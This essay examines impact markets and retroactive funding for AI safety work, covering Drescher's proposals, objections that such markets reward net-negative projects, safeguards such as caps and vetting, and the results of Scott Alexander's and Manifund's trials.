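The case for paying by results starts with the cost of vetting. A foundation can spend weeks on research before it grants $1 million, but the same research would cost a large share of a $20,000 grant. In *AI Safety Impact Markets*, Drescher used Open Philanthropy as her example. Its total giving declined for grant sizes below $1 million, and the number of grants also declined for sizes below $50,000. Venture capital firms have the same problem with very young companies, so they leave the first $100,000 to wealthy individuals and the founders' friends and family. Drescher wanted donors to do that job in AI safety, where projects were struggling to raise $2,000.

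Some donors learn who does good work without trying, because they work in the field or share a flat with a researcher. A person who takes a highly paid job in order to give money away may have only a few hours a year to choose charities. Drescher thought that donors close to the field could spend about a thousand times as many hours absorbing relevant knowledge. These donors also live almost everywhere, while a funder in London or Berkeley can know only a fraction of the world's founders.

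Retroactive payment was supposed to put this knowledge to use. In 2022 Drescher's team argued that if a funder expects one grant in ten to succeed, paying only for successes cuts its work to a tenth. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that failed projects never apply for a reward and that a finished project is no harder to judge than a proposal. A foundation can also delegate small grants to regrantors, as Manifund does, without paying retroactively. Retroactive rewards add a test of who chose well, but its reliability depends on how well the finished projects are judged.

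### Gains without losses

The best-known objection came from two EA Forum users, Ofer and Owen (2022), in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*. They pointed out that a project's certificates are worth zero whether it did terrible harm or did nothing. Investors profit when a project does good, but lose only what they paid when it does harm.

Suppose a project costs $20,000 and is equally likely to do $100,000 worth of good or $200,000 worth of harm. On average it does $50,000 worth of harm, so nobody should start it. But if a funder pays full value for successes and ignores failures, the investors receive $100,000 half the time and nothing otherwise. They can expect $50,000 back on their $20,000, even if they all know the project is a bad idea.

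Ofer and Owen worried most about work on catastrophic risks, where well-intentioned projects can easily backfire. A machine-learning experiment may speed up AI development, a clumsy campaign may discredit its cause, and a paper may draw attention to dangerous information. In the comments, one of them used OpenAI as an example, without claiming that it had done more harm than good. If investors had seen a 10% chance that someone would one day pay $1 billion for OpenAI's certificates, those certificates could have been worth $100 million at the start, even if everyone had thought founding the company was a mistake.

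Several readers replied that ordinary business works the same way. Limited liability lets shareholders walk away from a failed company, and societies accept this because too few people would otherwise invest in new ventures. But as one answer in the thread put it, a startup usually grows if its product is good and stops if it is bad. The people it harms can also sue. A safety project's effects may last long after it ends, and nobody may know for years whether they were good. This contrast with startups is convincing for a dangerous research result, which researchers cannot take back once they publish it, but less so for a reading group or a podcast.

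A reader also asked whether the downsides of impact markets really outweighed the benefits. The author conceded that an efficient market would fund some excellent projects that other funders miss, but argued that it could not reliably separate them from harmful ones. The author added that if only the market funded a project, no conventional funder in effective altruism had chosen it. That is a bad sign if those funders looked at the project and turned it down, but they may never have heard of it, and the market's purpose was to find such projects.

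A commenter under *Being an individual alignment grantmaker* raised the more specific concern that current designs for markets that pay for public goods would make the problem of controlling AI worse. The commenter reasoned that AI progress depends largely on knowledge and software that anyone can use once they exist, so these markets would create a strong incentive to speed it up. One evaluator had a similar worry, on a smaller scale, about FAR AI's code-generation paper.

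### Caps, vetting and exposés

Drescher had identified the danger before Ofer and Owen wrote about it. As her main remedy, she proposed in her March 2022 post *Toward Impact Markets* to cap rewards at a project's ex ante value. In the example above, that value is negative, so a funder who follows the rule pays nothing even if the project succeeds. Investors who expect this have no reason to back the project.

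Ofer and Owen doubted that funders would keep to such a rule. Many would prefer something simpler, such as "you should buy impact that you like". The price of a certificate also depends on the most generous buyer, so careful funders cannot cancel out the effect of a careless one.

Even a careful funder is prone to hindsight bias. A judge who knows that the project succeeded may overestimate its original chances. In the example, the ex ante value is positive if the judge puts the chance of success above two in three. At 90%, the judge would approve a reward of up to $70,000. Investors would receive it half the time, for an average of $35,000, and backing the project would again be profitable.

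The team answered that anyone with money and a large Twitter following could already reward whatever they liked, and that existing prizes don't seem to routinely cause catastrophes. Drescher compared the platform to a bazaar that might attract people selling stolen goods, but wouldn't add to theft if its security were tight enough to make other places more convenient for thieves. One critic replied that the comparison assumes thieves already have somewhere to sell, whereas hardly anyone was paying retroactively for work on catastrophic risks, so a successful market would create that trade and might inspire less careful imitators.

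The critic was right about the bazaar, but the team made a better point about investors. It thought very few would bet serious money on a careless buyer turning up later if the major funders had not said they wanted the project. Impact Markets' own history fits this, since the platform struggled to find any buyers.

Vetting was the second safeguard. The team ran the marketplace on its own server, could delete any certificate, and offered Ofer and Owen places on a committee to screen projects. Drescher also wanted to limit certificates to work with a clear owner and end date, such as papers and articles, and to exclude new organisations and outreach campaigns. This would have kept out much of what the critics feared, but also a good deal of useful AI safety work. The critics also worried about the incentives of the people doing the vetting. If founders of an impact market could later sell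 certificates for having built it, they would gain from a success and lose little from a disaster. Ofer and Owen therefore wanted all work on impact markets to be paid for in advance. The team had accepted entries about impact markets in its 2022 contest but was ready to exclude them in future.

A third idea was to pay people to expose bad projects. Dawn Drescher's *Intellectual Turing Test Red-Teaming Impact Markets* contains an imaginary debate with Ofer, which she wrote to check whether she understood his position. (He replied that he did not endorse the lines she had given him.) She proposed bounties for showing that a project had been a bad bet from the start, and easy ways to bet against certificates (short selling). She foresaw that an exposé might come after the harm was done, and answered that ordinary grantmakers also make mistakes and that existing prizes had weaker safeguards.

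Bounties might work, but short selling probably would not. A critic gave the example of a harmful project with a 10% chance of turning out well. Its certificates would be worth $1 million if it did and nothing otherwise, so they are worth $100,000 today. Anyone who sells them short for less than that because the project is harmful will lose money on average, since $100,000 is a correct estimate of what buyers will pay.

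Readers suggested making investors liable for harm. The backers of the example project could be required to post collateral and forfeit it if the project did harm, which would happen half the time. Their expected profit would disappear only if the collateral exceeded $60,000, three times the cost of the project, and few small projects could raise that much. Drescher liked the idea of insurance, which would spread the cost. But founders would have to buy it before starting, when hardly any of them are thinking about selling certificates, and no insurer could pay for the catastrophes that matter most in AI safety.

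Quick judging also offered some protection. In the 2022 contest, the team rewarded work soon after publication, when little had happened that could bias the judges. Drescher expected later cycles to last a year or two. A retroactive funder that waits longer learns more about the results, as it wants to, but inevitably finds it harder to remember how the project looked at the start.

### When donors earn scores

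Replacing certificates with donor scores removed much of the problem. A donor who gave $20,000 to the example project would not get the money back if it succeeded, so profit was no longer a reason to back it. Ofer and Owen had exempted systems that merely divide credit among a project's contributors, and said they favored experimenting with them.

The contest still rewarded ambition. Neither the donor scores nor the evaluators' credits subtracted anything for harm, so backing a harmful project hurt a donor's rank no more than backing a useless one. Suppose a donor can be the sole backer of either the example project, which is equally likely to earn 100 points or none, or a safe project that will certainly earn 40. A donor who wants to climb the ranking should choose the example project because it averages 50 points, even though it does harm on average and the safe project does good.

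The instructions addressed this problem in principle by telling evaluators to judge projects by their ex ante value. But the evaluators were looking back at existing work, so hindsight could affect them as it would a funder. The team also removed projects that looked harmful. The remaining incentive was small because there were no prizes and donors had to spend their own money. Drescher's third phase, in which investors would buy and sell credits for dollars, would have brought back the whole problem.

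### Research without reliable feedback

In the comments under *AI Safety Impact Markets*, a safety researcher who had worked with MATS, a training programme for the field, raised another objection, which applies to scores as much as to certificates. The researcher thought the whole system depended on its evaluations, and that nobody yet understood technical alignment research well enough to make good ones. Even if Paul Christiano, one of the field's leading researchers, spent two weeks analysing each project, the result would not be what the researcher meant by reliable feedback.

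Funding the projects with the best evidence of impact may not lead researchers to pursue the projects with the highest expected impact. One researcher might improve an existing safety test and publish the result within six months, while another spends two years looking for a new way to state the problem and may find nothing. The first would have something to show an evaluator. If the field needs the second kind of work more, a system that rewards visible results will draw people away from it. The commenter thought that existing funders already favored incremental research with predictable outputs and saw little use in "building more roads to the same destinations".

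The commenter argued that waiting for results helps less than one might hope in alignment research, because the later evaluation is still a guess made with very little understanding and only slightly more information than the first. The system may still seem to work, because evaluators' guesses tend to agree with one another. The commenter limited this criticism to technical research and was much less pessimistic about judging campaigns for a pause in AI development, which are messy but fairly well understood as a kind of activity.

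The commenter feared that researchers would take too few risks, whereas Ofer and Owen feared that investors would take too many. Both can be right, because the incentive depends on who pays and for what. A rich funder who pays full value for rare successes encourages gambling, while evaluators who divide a small budget among visible outputs, as the platform's evaluators did in 2023, encourage caution.

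Drescher replied that the platform's projects had no better source of money. Most of the founders she knew were living on savings, small grants or help from friends. Their choice was between continuing for another quarter with a little extra money and going back to jobs in industry, not between safe and ambitious research. She added that large funders also rely on visible achievements. No funder can take into account someone's gift for introducing the right people to each other at conferences, since even that person may not know about it. The sums at stake were too small to change anyone's research plans, and founders would at most make easy adjustments, such as recording a talk or adding a feedback survey.

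The commenter did not accept that simple adjustments could make the most important projects easy to judge, since such projects try to go well beyond what anyone currently understands. The commenter also thought the platform should be compared with other systems that might get more people to do more valuable work for the same cost, not just with no funding at all. Drescher hoped that specialised firms would eventually define standards for neglected kinds of work, as the Impact Genome, a database of charitable outcomes, had done for 176 kinds. But a firm can write a standard only for work it can describe, and the commenter expected some of the most valuable research to be work nobody had thought of yet.

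Drescher and the commenter agreed on a lot. Both wanted more money for the field, and both doubted that impact could be measured well. Drescher described herself as the more pessimistic of the two about measurement, and suspected that a project's expected value might be undefined even in principle, though she was more hopeful that time would help. The commenter would have been surprised if such a system did more harm than good while it was small, and mainly worried that a large one would crowd out something better. Drescher's reply is therefore a good defence of the platform in 2023, when it had little money to distort anything with, but a much weaker defence of the large market she hoped to build.

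### A market with real certificates

Scott Alexander described the results of his trial of impact certificates with Manifold Markets in Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results*. Six months after investors backed the trial's 18 forecasting projects, five judges estimated the value of each project, and the organisers offered to buy its certificates at the median estimate.

At those prices, only one project made money for its investors. Max Morawski had planned to teach workshops on rationality and effective altruism to about ten people at the University of Maryland, but 60 came. Benjamin Cosman had bought the whole project for $300 and received $7,500. Morawski earned nothing because he had kept no shares. Alexander offered to cover some of his other expenses.

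The organisers then raised their offers for two other projects they especially liked. This brought the number of profitable projects to three and the total cost to about $31,000. Investors had spent $33,220 on work that the judges first valued at $21,125.

The trial's organisers thought they would have chosen projects better than the investors did, whereas in the malaria example from Astral Codex Ten, an impact market saves a foundation money because investors choose better than the foundation would. Investors put the most money, $8,000, into subsidising real-money bets on the prediction market Polymarket, and the judges could not see what this added to the many bets already there. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news site built from prediction-market odds, because its founder wanted to sell it at a valuation of $20,000. He built it anyway, and the organisers valued it at $6,000,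 which would have made it the second most successful project. Alexander noted that in an ordinary grants round the founder could have asked for what the site cost to make.

Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10. The mechanism had worked, in that investors funded projects, judges valued them and nobody complained of being cheated. But he called the disagreement between investors and funders "pretty damning", since investors in an impact market are supposed to predict what funders will want. Eighteen tiny projects are too little evidence to tell whether investors would learn to do this with practice. Alexander also pointed out that the market was artificial, with one final buyer, a fixed date of sale and a budget that did not grow with the projects' success.

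The judges also had trouble valuing the projects. Alexander roughly estimated that the Maryland workshops were worth $100,000, based on guesses about how many students would later donate or take useful jobs. He then lowered the figure because the same reasoning would make education look better than everything else. The judges disagreed most about Devansh Mehta's attempt to build an impact market for investigative journalism in India. The median recommendation was $1,000, but Marcus Abramovitch, a judge chosen for being Manifold's top-ranked forecaster, recommended $50,000, more than twice what the other judges had assigned to all 18 projects combined.

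Mehta's project was unfinished, so the judges had to guess how it would turn out, as any other grantmaker would, and Alexander felt that they had "failed the concept of impact markets". He let Mehta and his main investor choose between $1,000 immediately and up to $10,000 later if the project succeeded. Most alignment research would also leave judges guessing after six months. Using the median further hurt long shots, because it ignored how enthusiastic Abramovitch was. The credits that Drescher's evaluators divided that autumn also limited enthusiasts' influence, but to a lesser extent.

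### After the trial

For a second version, Alexander planned to ask established charitable funds to treat buying a certificate as a normal grant. Investors could then study what those funds had supported before. The 2024 round of ACX Grants, his blog's grant programme, tested this with several such funds as possible buyers and covered AI alignment among other subjects.

Manifund, which hosted the round, reported that Alexander's programme gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects, while investors gave about $50,000 to 12 others. Only projects that an experienced funder had declined to fund directly could sell certificates. This made the round a hard test, although impact markets are meant to find good projects that funders overlook. Manifund struggled to interest investors and had yet to see a case in which certificates "led to better funding decisions".

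By 2026, even sympathetic people had lost interest. In *What happened to impact markets*, a Manifund co-founder described proposing a session on them at a conference where the speakers included Alexander and Christiano, who had helped invent the idea. Nobody signed up. The co-founder still thought impact markets were the best way known to coordinate large-scale charitable giving, and that new AI money entering philanthropy made this a good time to try again. Language models might also lower the cost of estimating what unusual projects are worth.

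The retrospective proposed that founders set up companies instead of charities, as a simpler way to get most of the benefits. A small fund, such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, could buy shares early. A large funder could later pay the company a prize for good work, or invest at a higher valuation and let the early backers sell their shares. Company law already covers ownership, so nobody would need to invent a certificate.

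This would remove much of the legal trouble that helped end certificates at Impact Markets, but both main objections would remain. Shareholders in a company also gain from its successes without paying for most of the harm it does, and the large funder still has to decide which safety work was good. Much of the field's best work is also done at nonprofits, such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

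Manifund planned play-money demonstrations for them. It would publish its impact calculations and try to convince donors that they were better than anyone else's, as the charity evaluator GiveWell did in its early years. It expected to compare funds that make AI safety grants first and individual research groups later.
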